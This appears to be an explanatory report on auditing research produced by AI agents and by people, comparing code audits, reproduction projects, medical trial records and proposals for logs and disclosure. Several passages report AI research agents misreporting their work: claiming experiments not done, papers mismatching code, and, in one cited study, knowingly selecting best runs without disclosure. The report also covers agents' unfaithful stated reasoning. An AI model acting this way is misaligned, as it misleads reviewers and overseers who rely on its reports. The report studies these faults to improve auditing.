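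None of the four studies put human-written papers through the same audit, so these rates can't show whether AI agents report their work less accurately than people do.

### How many findings concern the four faults?

The seven kinds of failure in *Into the Unknown* add up to 304 findings, counting each submission once for every kind of failure it contains. Of these, 243 (80%) concern papers that do not match their code, numbers that contradict the evidence, or claims of work the agent did not complete. Only 23 (8%) concern the use of held-out data during development, a form of leakage. Some of the 21 misleading comparisons may involve flattering metrics or selected results, but the published categories are too broad to tell.

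Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the individual grading items. Submissions failed 52% of the items about whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those about tracing numbers, but only 5% of those about selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also say that submissions almost never failed the items for test-set leakage, whereas Lee and colleagues' leakage category includes 23 of 135 submissions (17%). Lee and colleagues may have included failures from other items in that category.

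In the FARS reviews, the four faults would mostly fall under faulty experimental design. Of the 47 reviews that recorded a violation, 22 mentioned faulty design, a category that also includes other unfair comparisons. In *ScientistOne*, four papers took their score from the wrong experiment, which resembles post-hoc selection, and at least three used the wrong metric or misread the right one. By comparison, 36 papers described a method that did not match their code, and 66 references across the 75 papers did not exist.

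These low counts don't establish that the four faults are rare. *ScientistOne* fixed the tasks and the scoring, so the systems had almost no chance to choose a benchmark that favored them. *Into the Unknown* fixed much of the experimental setting to keep the results comparable. FARS did choose its own datasets, and 46.8% of its reviews included the complaint that the evaluation was too narrow. But the eight types of problem did not include biased benchmark selection, so nobody counted how often the missing datasets would have made the results look worse.

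Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, an October 2026 Epoch AI study that gave agents more freedom and did find post-hoc selection. The agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice. Once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

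## What has checking human-written research against its records found?

Medical researchers were comparing published papers with fuller records long before AI agents could audit code. They could do this because drug companies have to give regulators far more information than they publish.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

To sell a drug in the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the plan for each trial it will rely on. The plan names a primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked. When the trial ends, FDA reviewers reanalyse the data. The agency's files therefore cover trials that never appeared in a journal.

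*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared those files with what journals published for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as a success | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same as previous column) | 1 |
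| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to be successes. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were successes. The drugs still beat placebo in the complete data, but the average effect was about a third larger in the journals, at 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31.

The 22 unpublished trials resemble the runs that a machine-learning team leaves out of its paper. Turner and colleagues could not tell how many of them the companies had held back and how many the journals had rejected. The 11 trials published as successes are closer to metric misuse. In each, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the primary outcome, but the paper presented a better result as the main one. Nine of the 11 papers omitted the primary result.

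### Outcomes that changed between the plan and the paper

COMPare, a project led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, looked for switched outcomes in new papers. For six weeks from October 2015, the team checked all 67 clinical trials published in five leading medical journals against the plans written before the trials, or against public registry entries where no plan was available.

On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its planned secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes that were not in the plan. Researchers may change outcomes if they disclose it, so COMPare counted only undisclosed changes. The team judged that 58 of the 67 papers needed correcting and sent the journals a letter about each. The five journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

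One missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter, so the figure of 58 papers doesn't mean that 58 trials misled doctors about the main result. But someone who read only the paper would not have known that anything had changed.

### Tamiflu and the clinical study reports

The dispute over the flu drug Tamiflu began with a 2003 article that pooled ten trials by the drug's manufacturer, Roche. The article concluded that Tamiflu cut hospital admissions by more than half, and governments stockpiled it partly to prevent such complications. Eight of the ten trials had never been published in full.

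Reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, spent years asking for the clinical study reports from trials of Tamiflu. These reports can run to thousands of pages per trial and include the trial's plan, blank copies of the forms that doctors filled in and detailed tables of results. In 2014, Jefferson and colleagues published a review that was based on these reports instead of journal articles and included 20 Tamiflu trials.

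They found that the drug shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, with no reliable reduction in hospital admissions. The drug caused vomiting in nearly five more adults per hundred. The forms also weakened the claim that Tamiflu prevents pneumonia. Many trials had relied on patients' own reports of pneumonia, and the benefit was not significant in the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

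Two teams had far more to work from than the published papers, but they still disagreed about which patients to count. In 2015, Dobson and colleagues, funded by Roche, analysed data on individual patients and found fewer hospital admissions among those with confirmed influenza who took the drug. Jefferson and colleagues had counted everyone who entered the trials, because doctors often prescribe the drug before knowing whether a patient has influenza.

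### Checking the code behind 100 conference papers

Machine learning has no regulator that collects research files, so auditors of human-written papers usually start with the code that authors release. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues describe AuditOwl, which uses a language model to compare a paper's claims with its code. A separate pass then tries to refute each finding. They ran AuditOwl on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track.

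AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of the papers. It reported 609 discrepancies in them, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as high or medium in severity. Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could locate for every result it traced. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or mismatches between the method described and the one actually used, but AuditOwl also found bugs and serious methodological problems.

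Eleven machine-learning researchers then judged 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They considered two (1.7%) incorrect and 12 (10.0%) either incorrect or trivial. If the same proportion held for all 609 findings, about 550 would be worth an author's attention, or roughly six per paper with code. This is good evidence that the problems are real, but it doesn't show how many AuditOwl missed, because the researchers judged only what it had flagged.

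A real mismatch between a paper and its code can have an ordinary cause. *SciCoQA* (2026), which collects such mismatches, lists several: different people wrote the paper and the code, the writers simplified the description to make it readable, or someone updated the code but not the manuscript. It doesn't count a difference in default settings as a mismatch if a user can select the paper's values through a configuration file. Otherwise, an auditor who ran the program without the right file could accuse the researchers of using the wrong settings.

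Users of research code run into similar problems. *ReproRepo* (2026) tested whether AI agents could find the obstacles that people had reported on the code pages of 1,149 recent machine-learning papers by reading each paper and its code. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, raised at least one problem related to those reports for about 90% of the papers, although the agents often failed to identify the exact location. Raising one related problem is an easy standard to meet. The study also included only papers with reported problems, so it gives little evidence of how common such obstacles are.

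Many papers can't be checked this way. *Position* (2026) searched papers from five large conferences for links to code and found them in about half. AuditOwl's figure of 87% is higher partly because Iversen and colleagues sampled only empirical papers, which are more likely to have code to release.

### What authors did when an auditor asked

Unlike AuditOwl, the audit in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) involved the papers' authors from the beginning. Before publication, an agent checked all 36 papers accepted by the conference STAI-X 2026, and a paper with an unresolved problem could not enter the proceedings.

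The authors filled in a checklist row for every table and figure with experimental results. Each row listed the command to run, the expected output and running time, the acceptable numerical difference, and whether the released files could reproduce all, part or none of the result. One agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each result, and another decided whether the authors needed to do anything. Human reviewers approved every request before the authors saw it.

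The agents examined 133 results and the reviewers sent out 20 requests, concerning ten papers. Nine of the 20 concerned a single paper.

| Outcome of the check | Request to the authors | No request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code produced new output | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| The code did not produce new output | 17 | 68 | 85 |

The conference would have made 68 unnecessary requests if it had treated every failed run as the authors' fault. The most common obstacle was the agent's budget, since 68 results needed more time or computing power than it had. Not all of these were the results behind the 68 unnecessary requests. Three of the successful runs gave mismatched or incomplete results.

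All ten teams replied and updated their code. Four added data, two revised the manuscript, and five explained which results the files were meant to reproduce or how to read the output. One team admitted that scripts listed in its checklist were missing, supplied them and corrected the checklist. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, but not always because someone had reproduced the result. The agent had run the revised code successfully in nine cases, but in six it could confirm only that the missing code had been added.

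These authors were more responsive than the medical journals that COMPare wrote to, and they had a strong reason to respond because publication depended on it. The requests were also specific, and the authors could usually satisfy them by uploading a file. They might have been less willing to answer if asked why the paper left out half the runs.

Dong and colleagues also tested how much the checklist influenced the agent. They audited the ten papers again, three times with the completed checklist and three times with a blank one. The agent called for action in 68 of 117 judgments (58%) with the authors' answers and in 84 (72%) without them. Some of the difference arose because the answers prevented misunderstandings. But one completed checklist included an instruction to assemble a table from saved results, and in all three audits the agent did so without rerunning the experiments. In an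 audit with a blank checklist, the agent traced the numbers further back and found that the code for generating the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

### Rerunning papers from ICML 2026

Two much larger projects reran papers from ICML 2026. The fullest account of one, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), is in Chinese. In that project, SAI, co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. Its system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper's claims.

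Only 104 of the 168 papers had public code. SAI completed 105 reproductions. It confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in eight. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports the same counts, but out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. The share with more than 80% of claims confirmed is therefore 7.6% or 8.7%, depending on which total is used.

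The typical paper had 28% to 30% of its claims confirmed. Excluding experiments that SAI never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for raises the figure to between 42% and 50%. Broken software, missing files and incomplete instructions caused many of the remaining failures, and four papers depended on language models that their developers had since withdrawn. The results therefore do not show that more than 90% of the best papers are unsound.

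Some of the mismatches are harder to excuse. One paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the released model, the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as high. Another paper contained a table of scores from a judge model, but the released code included neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores.

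SAI estimated that rerunning a paper in full would cost a median of $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. The estimate exceeded $100,000 for 17 papers and was nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to catch an unsound large experiment by rerunning all of it.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, spread the work among volunteers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used coding agents over 19 days to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge assessed their 6,816 logbooks and found at least one confirmed claim in 51% of the papers and a falsified or disputed claim in 23%. In 266 papers (12%), every claim examined was reproduced.

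The 23% is an uncertain estimate of how many papers are wrong, because independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Missing files and scaled-down experiments were common difficulties. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers read the logbooks themselves before awarding prizes, but they could hardly read all 6,816. Dong and colleagues describe one accusation that the organisers had to withdraw because the volunteer had compared two running times given in different units.

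### A reproducible number can still be wrong

Rerunning code tests whether it produces the published number. It doesn't test whether the code calculates the right thing. Suppose an economist surveys 1,000 households, and the data file records 9999 wherever someone refused to state their weekly income. The 980 households that answered earn $400 a week on average. If the code forgets to remove the 20 refusals, it calculates

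(980 × 400 + 20 × 9,999) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 592

Anyone who reruns the code will get $592, to the last decimal place. The result is perfectly reproducible and almost 50% too high.

Published papers can contain errors even when rerunning their code reproduces the results. An audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science found that 85% were computationally reproducible, but 26 of the 110 contained substantive coding errors. The audit is described in a World Bank post, which Torres (2026) summarises in *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science.

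Some of the articles with substantive errors must have been reproducible. If 85% of the articles were reproducible, 16 or 17 were not. Even if all of those contained substantive errors, at least nine reproducible articles did too. If substantive errors were equally common in reproducible and non-reproducible articles, about 22 reproducible articles contained them.

The figures closely match those in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), in which Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues reproduced 110 articles from leading journals in the same two fields and reanalysed them using other reasonable choices, such as a different sample or different control variables. About 70% of the reanalyses gave a significant effect in the same direction as the original. A result can therefore be reproduced and contain no coding error, but still depend on one of several defensible choices.

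Rerunning a paper's code also doesn't reveal leakage. For the four faulty civil-war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan found, it would have reproduced the inflated scores.

A number that doesn't match can also mislead an auditor. The Russian-language article *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to reproduce astronomical research from the papers. For one study, they ran 12 analyses of the same data, all fixed in advance. The distances ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Only one analysis, which included a small correction to the stars' measured positions, matched the published value of about 2.70. The correction was in the original paper, but the agents had not understood that it mattered.

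An auditor who had tried one of the other 11 analyses could have wrongly reported that the paper's number was false. The matching analysis doesn't prove the paper right either, because one of 12 attempts may match by luck. The auditor has to know why the correction belongs in the calculation, and knowing astronomy helps more with that than having the code.

### The runs that nobody released

The medical audits could expose selective reporting because someone outside the research team held a record made before the results came in. Machine-learning auditors seldom have an equivalent:

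| Record in medicine | What it exposed | Equivalent in machine learning | Do human authors usually release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA's list of trials | Trials that never reached a journal | A list of every run | Seldom |
| The plan or registry entry | Switched outcomes | A dated plan naming the datasets and metrics | Seldom |
| The clinical study report | Weak measurements, missing details and side effects | Code, saved outputs and logs | Often the code, less often the rest |

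The code audits are therefore like a close inspection of only the 51 published antidepressant trials. It could have found faults in those trials, but it would not have found the 22 unsuccessful ones that nobody published.

The same gap limits what a successful rerun can establish. Suppose the leaf-disease team trained its model with 20 random seeds, saved the five best results and released a script that averages them. The script runs without errors and prints the number in the paper. AuditOwl would find the code that produced the result, and the agent at STAI-X would follow the team's instructions to the saved files. Neither could detect the other 15 runs. The audit could even make readers more confident in an inflated score.

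Retraining the model with new seeds can give an auditor a hint, but it takes far more compute than reading code. The version history may contain settings for an abandoned experiment, and if the saved files are numbered 3, 7 and 12, an auditor can ask what happened to the others. However, many authors clean up their code before releasing it, even when they have nothing to hide, and this removes such traces.

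Records of the missing runs often do exist, at least until someone deletes them, because many teams use tracking software that automatically saves each run's settings and scores. These records usually stay in the team's private account, along with the crashed jobs and half-finished ideas. So although code audits have found few cases of selective reporting, we would expect that whether authors selected their results rarely or all the time.

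## When is an audit wrong, and what can it not see?

An audit can flag a sound paper or pass a faulty one. In the 2025 experiment by Luo and colleagues, the auditor with logs and code caught 78.3% of the faulty projects and flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. Half of the projects were faulty by design. A particular fault may be much rarer among real submissions, in which case a flag is much less likely to be correct.

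### How many flags are right?

Suppose a conference audits 1,000 papers for one fault, and 500 of them have it. An auditor that flags about 78% of faulty papers and 30% of sound ones will flag about 392 of the faulty papers and 150 of the sound ones, so about 72% of its flags are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 papers have the fault, it flags about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Only about 22% of its flags are then right, even though its error rates are the same.

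In general, if *b* is the share of papers with the fault, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates,

share of flags that are right = (*b* × TPR) ÷ (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

When one paper in ten is faulty, about 22 of the 652 papers without a flag have the fault. A paper that passes the audit therefore has about a 3% chance of being faulty, down from 10% before the audit. The conference could use the audit to decide which papers need a closer look, but it shouldn't reject a paper because of a flag.

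A conference would probably check for all four faults, which makes false alarms more common. The auditor's false-positive rates for the four ranged from 22% to 42%. If the four checks erred independently, a paper with none of the faults would have a 77% chance of being flagged at least once.

These figures describe one fairly modest auditor, and they are sensitive to its false-positive rate. If that rate were 20% instead of 30%, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 22% to 30% when a tenth of the papers are faulty. Some audits do far better. Machine-learning researchers who judged 120 of AuditOwl's findings rejected fewer than 2% as incorrect. But AuditOwl mostly reported mismatches between papers and code, which are common and fairly easy to confirm.

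### When two checkers make the same mistakes

A second checker can remove many false alarms if the conference acts only on papers that both checkers flag. If both have the rates above and err independently, they will both flag 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of sound papers and 0.783 × 0.783 = 61% of faulty ones. The table applies this to 1,000 papers, 100 of them faulty. "Partly shared" means halfway between independent and identical errors.

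| Rule for flagging a paper | Faulty papers flagged, out of 100 | Sound papers flagged, out of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 78 | 270 | 22% |
| Both checkers, independent errors | 61 | 81 | 43% |
| Both checkers, partly shared errors | 70 | 176 | 28% |
| Both checkers, identical errors | 78 | 270 | 22% |
| Either checker, independent errors | 95 | 459 | 17% |

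Even if the two checkers' errors are independent, more than half of the flags are still wrong, and the conference misses 17 faulty papers that the first checker caught. If the checkers share half their errors, most of the improvement disappears.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so picking the two best models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different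 kind of automated judge.

Shared errors can also make a majority vote look more convincing than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used panels of language models to judge which of two systems was better. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant winner, but a test that allowed for correlated votes did not.

None of these experiments involved auditing research. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and tested 12 automated reviewers. Two of the strongest were the coding agent Claude Code and the researchers' own system, Skepthical. Although both had the same instructions, the correlation between the errors they caught in the astrophysics papers was only 0.27.

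That suggests combining reviewers can catch more errors. But the improvement in the table depends on whether two checkers raise the same false alarms, which is a separate question. Rerunning the code or asking a person who knows the field is probably a safer second check than using another language model, because it is less likely to repeat the first checker's mistakes.

### What automated auditors get wrong

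Besides its test on scientific code, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* includes studies of reported results and of data, with hypotheses fixed before the first model call. The results study used 74 small packages and a faulty version of each. Each package contained a program, its inputs, a run log, a results file and a short report.

In 49 of the faulty packages, the files were inconsistent with one another. A fixed program that traces every reported number to its source flagged all 49 and none of the clean packages. In the other 25, the log, the results file and the report all contained the same wrong number, and the program flagged none of them. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000.

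Claim tracing can therefore show that the files agree, but they may all be wrong. The language model could check for this because the calculations were small enough to do by hand, though two of its 23 flags rested on wrong calculations. Nobody can calculate the test accuracy of a large neural network by hand, so for most machine-learning papers an auditor would have to rerun the code to find such an error.

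In another of the studies, the auditor read the wrong program 384 times because of a similar mix-up. Every automated check passed, because the checks only confirmed that the program was the same in every condition.

GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. Eight of those 12 had real defects that the author had introduced by accident, so the false-positive rate was closer to 5% than the apparent 16%.

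In the data study, the auditors checked 280 small tables of measurements, half of them with a planted fault. A fixed program based on the tables' documentation found 92 of the 140 faulty tables, and GPT-5.6 Terra found 65. Together they found 112. The language model found some faults that can't be detected without understanding the subject. For instance, it flagged as impossible an average radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which can cause leakage and can be found by a program of a few lines.

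Reading the same work repeatedly catches more defects but can also flag correct work. On short general-purpose programs, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the defective ones in a single reading and 30.0% over eight readings, but the eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. These defects were harder to find than most, since every defective program had already passed a set of visible tests.

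The choice of model and instructions can matter even more. The next table shows the share of planted errors that three models caught in the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues when given only the papers. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long one was 978 lines.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
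|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, the best and worst models differed by 48.6 points on astrophysics and 52.8 on machine learning. An editor therefore learns very little from being told only that an AI system checked a paper. The choice of judge also mattered in *Into the Unknown*, where Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many of the sampled papers as GPT-6 Astra.

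For most of the 12 reviewers, fewer than 10% of their flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. That is a share of flags, so it isn't comparable with the 30% of sound projects that the auditor flagged in the 2025 experiment. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems. Automated checks and other language models judged which flags were false, and no person verified those judgments.

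An auditor may also have a useful tool and not use it. Claude Code could download the papers each manuscript cited, but its traces show it never did. It caught 27% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, caught 47%. Retrieval made no clear difference on machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature better.

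An auditor sometimes notices a fault but leaves it out of its verdict. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes this as one of the ways its reviewer failed in a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error. The reviewer, which ran on a small language model, reported 27% of the errors, the best result in the comparison.

### Work that left no record

Missing material is harder to notice than a visible mistake. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The remaining seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. The test didn't measure false alarms, and a language model decided which errors each system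 had caught.

Logs can have gaps of the same kind. Suppose the leaf team claims it used the test set only once. One authentic log entry for a second test contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the log captured every test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this reasoning to statements such as "every external action is logged". If a necessary record is missing, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

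The leaf project's record could look complete and still have several such gaps. A student may have tried a dozen settings on a laptop that doesn't send its runs to the shared log. Someone may have deleted a Git branch (a separate line of development) that held the only copy of an abandoned experiment. The team may have chosen the white-paper photographs after a pilot study, weeks before it set up the log. Two researchers may have agreed over lunch to drop a metric.

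Leakage can happen before the project begins. If the leaf team starts from a large model that was trained on the benchmark, the score may reflect memorised answers even if the team's code keeps the training and test photographs strictly apart. The project's log will contain no sign of this, and the model's developer may not have published the training data. The best check is to test the model on material created after its training ended, so the leaf team could photograph new plants. Zubeldia and colleagues did this by using only papers submitted after the knowledge cut-off of every model in their study.

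### Why commands are better evidence than stated reasons

An agent trace contains both what the agent did and what it wrote. If a trace includes a command that opened the file of test labels, together with the software's response, the auditor can be fairly sure that the agent opened the file. But if the agent wrote that it chose a dataset for its realism, the auditor knows only that the agent wrote this, not whether realism was the reason.

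Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects the real cause of its answer by adding a hint to the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and they then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that a model can go straight from the question to the answer and still write out plausible steps that played no part in producing it. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models may also keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

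Stated reasoning can still be useful. The same review notes that it tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and *Lie to Me* (2026) points to evidence that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. An agent can pick one of two datasets without much reasoning, so its explanation of that choice probably deserves less trust than the steps of a long calculation.

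Agents' accounts of their own actions can be unreliable too. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies the difference between what AI systems report doing and what they do, and likens it to unfaithful reasoning.

An agent's stated reason for picking a run is more useful to an auditor when it admits a problem. If the agent writes that it picked the run for its test score, the auditor has a strong lead to check against the commands. An agent that cites stability instead may still have been influenced by the test score. The commands can show that an agent opened a file, but not how the contents affected its next decision.

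### What independent records can establish

A record may be wrong because someone changed it later or because a program saved the wrong value originally. Tamper-evident logs reveal only later changes. Each entry has a checksum computed from its contents and the previous entry's checksum, so changing an old entry changes every checksum after it. If an outside party holds a copy of a recent checksum, an auditor can use it to check whether earlier entries have changed. A time-stamping service can also sign a checksum with the date. *NovaFabric* (2026), which uses both linked checksums and signed dates for records of AI agents, traces linked checksums back to work by Haber and Stornetta.

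These methods don't make a record true or complete. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) states that they can prove a record's existence and integrity, but not its authorship, truthfulness or correctness. It adds that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that keeps the log of its own agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its goals because its recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

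Zhao recommends checking that the agent's log is complete by comparing it with a record the agent doesn't write, such as the computing cluster's bill for a machine-learning project. The log of the smaller leaf project lists ten runs. Suppose nine finished in about two hours each, or 18 hours in total, and the other crashed within minutes. If the cluster charged the project for 44 hours, about 26 hours are unexplained, enough for 13 more runs.

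The team may have spent those hours preparing photographs, so the auditor should ask before drawing a conclusion. If the bill had been for 18 hours, the auditor could rule out further full-length runs on the cluster, but not runs on someone's laptop.

| Safeguard | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Linked checksums, with a copy held outside the team | Nobody has changed the earlier entries since the outside party received its copy | Whether the entries were true or complete |
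| Trusted time-stamp | A file, such as an analysis plan, existed by a certain date | Whether the team followed the plan, and whether it had others |
| Log kept by an independent party | Which actions went through that party's systems | What happened elsewhere, and why |
| Rerun | Whether the code and data produce the reported number | Whether the method was right, and how many other runs there were |

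Rerunning is the best of these safeguards against a wrong number that appears consistently in every file. In the results study from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, rerunning exposed 70 of the 74 faulty packages, including at least 21 of the 25 that claim tracing had missed. It missed the other four because the true and false values were both so close to zero that the comparison program treated them as equal.

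### Faults that no record can settle

Suppose the leaf team chose the white-paper photographs to compare its method with those in five earlier papers that had used them. It recorded this reason before the first experiment and repeated it in the paper. A plant scientist may still object that laboratory photographs can't answer a question about farmers' fields. Another may reply that a new method has to be comparable with the old ones. They disagree about what the study should have measured, even though they agree on every fact in the record.

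An auditor needs a standard to compare the work with, and sometimes none exists. In the study of general-purpose programs, language models from three families missed 57 defective programs in every reading. Two language models later judged that the written task did not make clear what 44 of these programs should have done. That figure is tentative because one of the two was the agent that had run the study. If it is roughly right, a better auditor would not have caught most of these defects.

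Tests of automated reviewers usually avoid such questions. Zubeldia and colleagues left out significance, missing controls and whether the experiments were adequate, because these generally have no clear right answer. Their detection rates therefore don't measure how well a reviewer would judge the leaf team's choice of photographs.

The auditor can still ask the team to test its finished model on the field photographs. Both scientists would then know how much the choice mattered. If accuracy fell sharply, the team could limit the paper's claim to laboratory pictures.

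## Should journals and conferences require logs and code?

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code with every paper that an AI scientist system produces, and to audit them. They base this on the experiment in which an auditor did much better with the logs and code than with the paper alone. NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, encourage authors to submit code but don't require it. Neither conference asks for logs in its instructions on code and AI use.

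### What three proposals would reveal

If an AI scientist system had carried out the leaf-disease project, the rule that Luo and colleagues propose would give reviewers the records of all 20 runs, but not of any work done outside the system. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to make their systems document every step, because the rule depends on it.

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, asks for a much shorter record, kept during the work, that would let others check the choices AI shaped. Journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not about those choices. An entry for the leaf project might state that an agent suggested the white-paper photographs and that the team agreed because earlier papers had used them. That entry would help an auditor judge the choice of benchmark, but it would not reveal a leak that nobody had noticed.

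Few researchers keep such records now. UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* reviews 547 environmental science papers that used language models and finds that they routinely name the model but almost never record which analyses it suggested and which of those the researchers rejected. The network promotes its own protocol for recording such decisions, so it has an interest in this result. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* argues for keeping records at the time because researchers may be unable to reconstruct their use of AI afterwards.

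Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, propose observing the whole process under a plan fixed in advance. Every change goes into version control. Each number in the paper links to a registered source, and a script inserts it so nobody types it by hand. Automated checks block files that break the rules and log every refusal. A person can overrule a block only by recording their name and reason, and whoever produced a file can't approve it.

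The plan also defines 21 measures of how well the team follows these rules. For each measure, the plan states in advance what it can't detect and how someone could inflate it, for example by splitting one change into several. The team must report missing values as missing rather than as zero.

Zhou and Yu tried this on a study of provincial funding guidelines. A test that the study's team had fixed in advance failed, and the team stopped work, as its own stopping rule required. The researchers observed themselves on one project in one laboratory, with no control group, so they don't claim that the method improves research. The method is also laborious, since settling the official starting time of the observation took seven reviews. The system records nothing when someone pastes material straight into an outside language model.

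The table applies the proposals to the leaf project, with two simpler requirements for comparison.

| What the authors submit | Would it reveal the 19 unreported runs? | Would it reveal test photographs in the training set? | Would it reveal why the team chose a dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement on AI use | No | No | Seldom |
| Code alone | Seldom | Often | Seldom |
| Trattner's decision record | Only if someone wrote them down | No | Yes, if AI shaped the choice |
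| Complete logs and code | Yes | Often | Sometimes, in the agent trace |
| The process record of Zhou and Yu | Probably, for work inside the system | Only if someone checks the code | Only if the team recorded it |

### What conferences ask for now

NeurIPS (2026) lets authors of main-track papers upload code and data in a ZIP file of up to 100 megabytes, but reviewers don't have to read it. Authors must complete a checklist and describe any AI agent that is an important, original or non-standard part of their method, but they needn't document basic help with code. NeurIPS also asks for a partly optional report on the computing resources they used. An auditor could compare that report with the logged runs, but NeurIPS doesn't use it for reviewing. Sharing code is "strongly recommended" for the NeurIPS reproducibility track, which presents papers accepted by the journal TMLR.

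For its 2027 conference, ICLR also encourages authors to submit code but lets reviewers ignore it. It requires a section on AI use. Under its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, the uses that authors must disclose include generating synthetic data, designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. ICLR only recommends disclosing that AI suggested experimental parameters or edited code. Authors who follow the policy honestly should therefore disclose that a system invented its dataset, as happened in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, but they needn't disclose that an agent tried 20 settings and kept the best.

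Kretschmer (2026) also wants journals and conferences in mathematics to require detailed disclosures. *On AI Disclosures* opens with its own, which lists the tasks for which the author used GPT-5.6 Sol, such as checking facts and assembling the bibliography. That is enough for an essay, but an equally detailed statement about an experiment could still leave out the failed runs. *Disclosure is not documentation* makes a similar point about psychology and health research, where a brief declaration can satisfy a journal's policy without describing the workflow.

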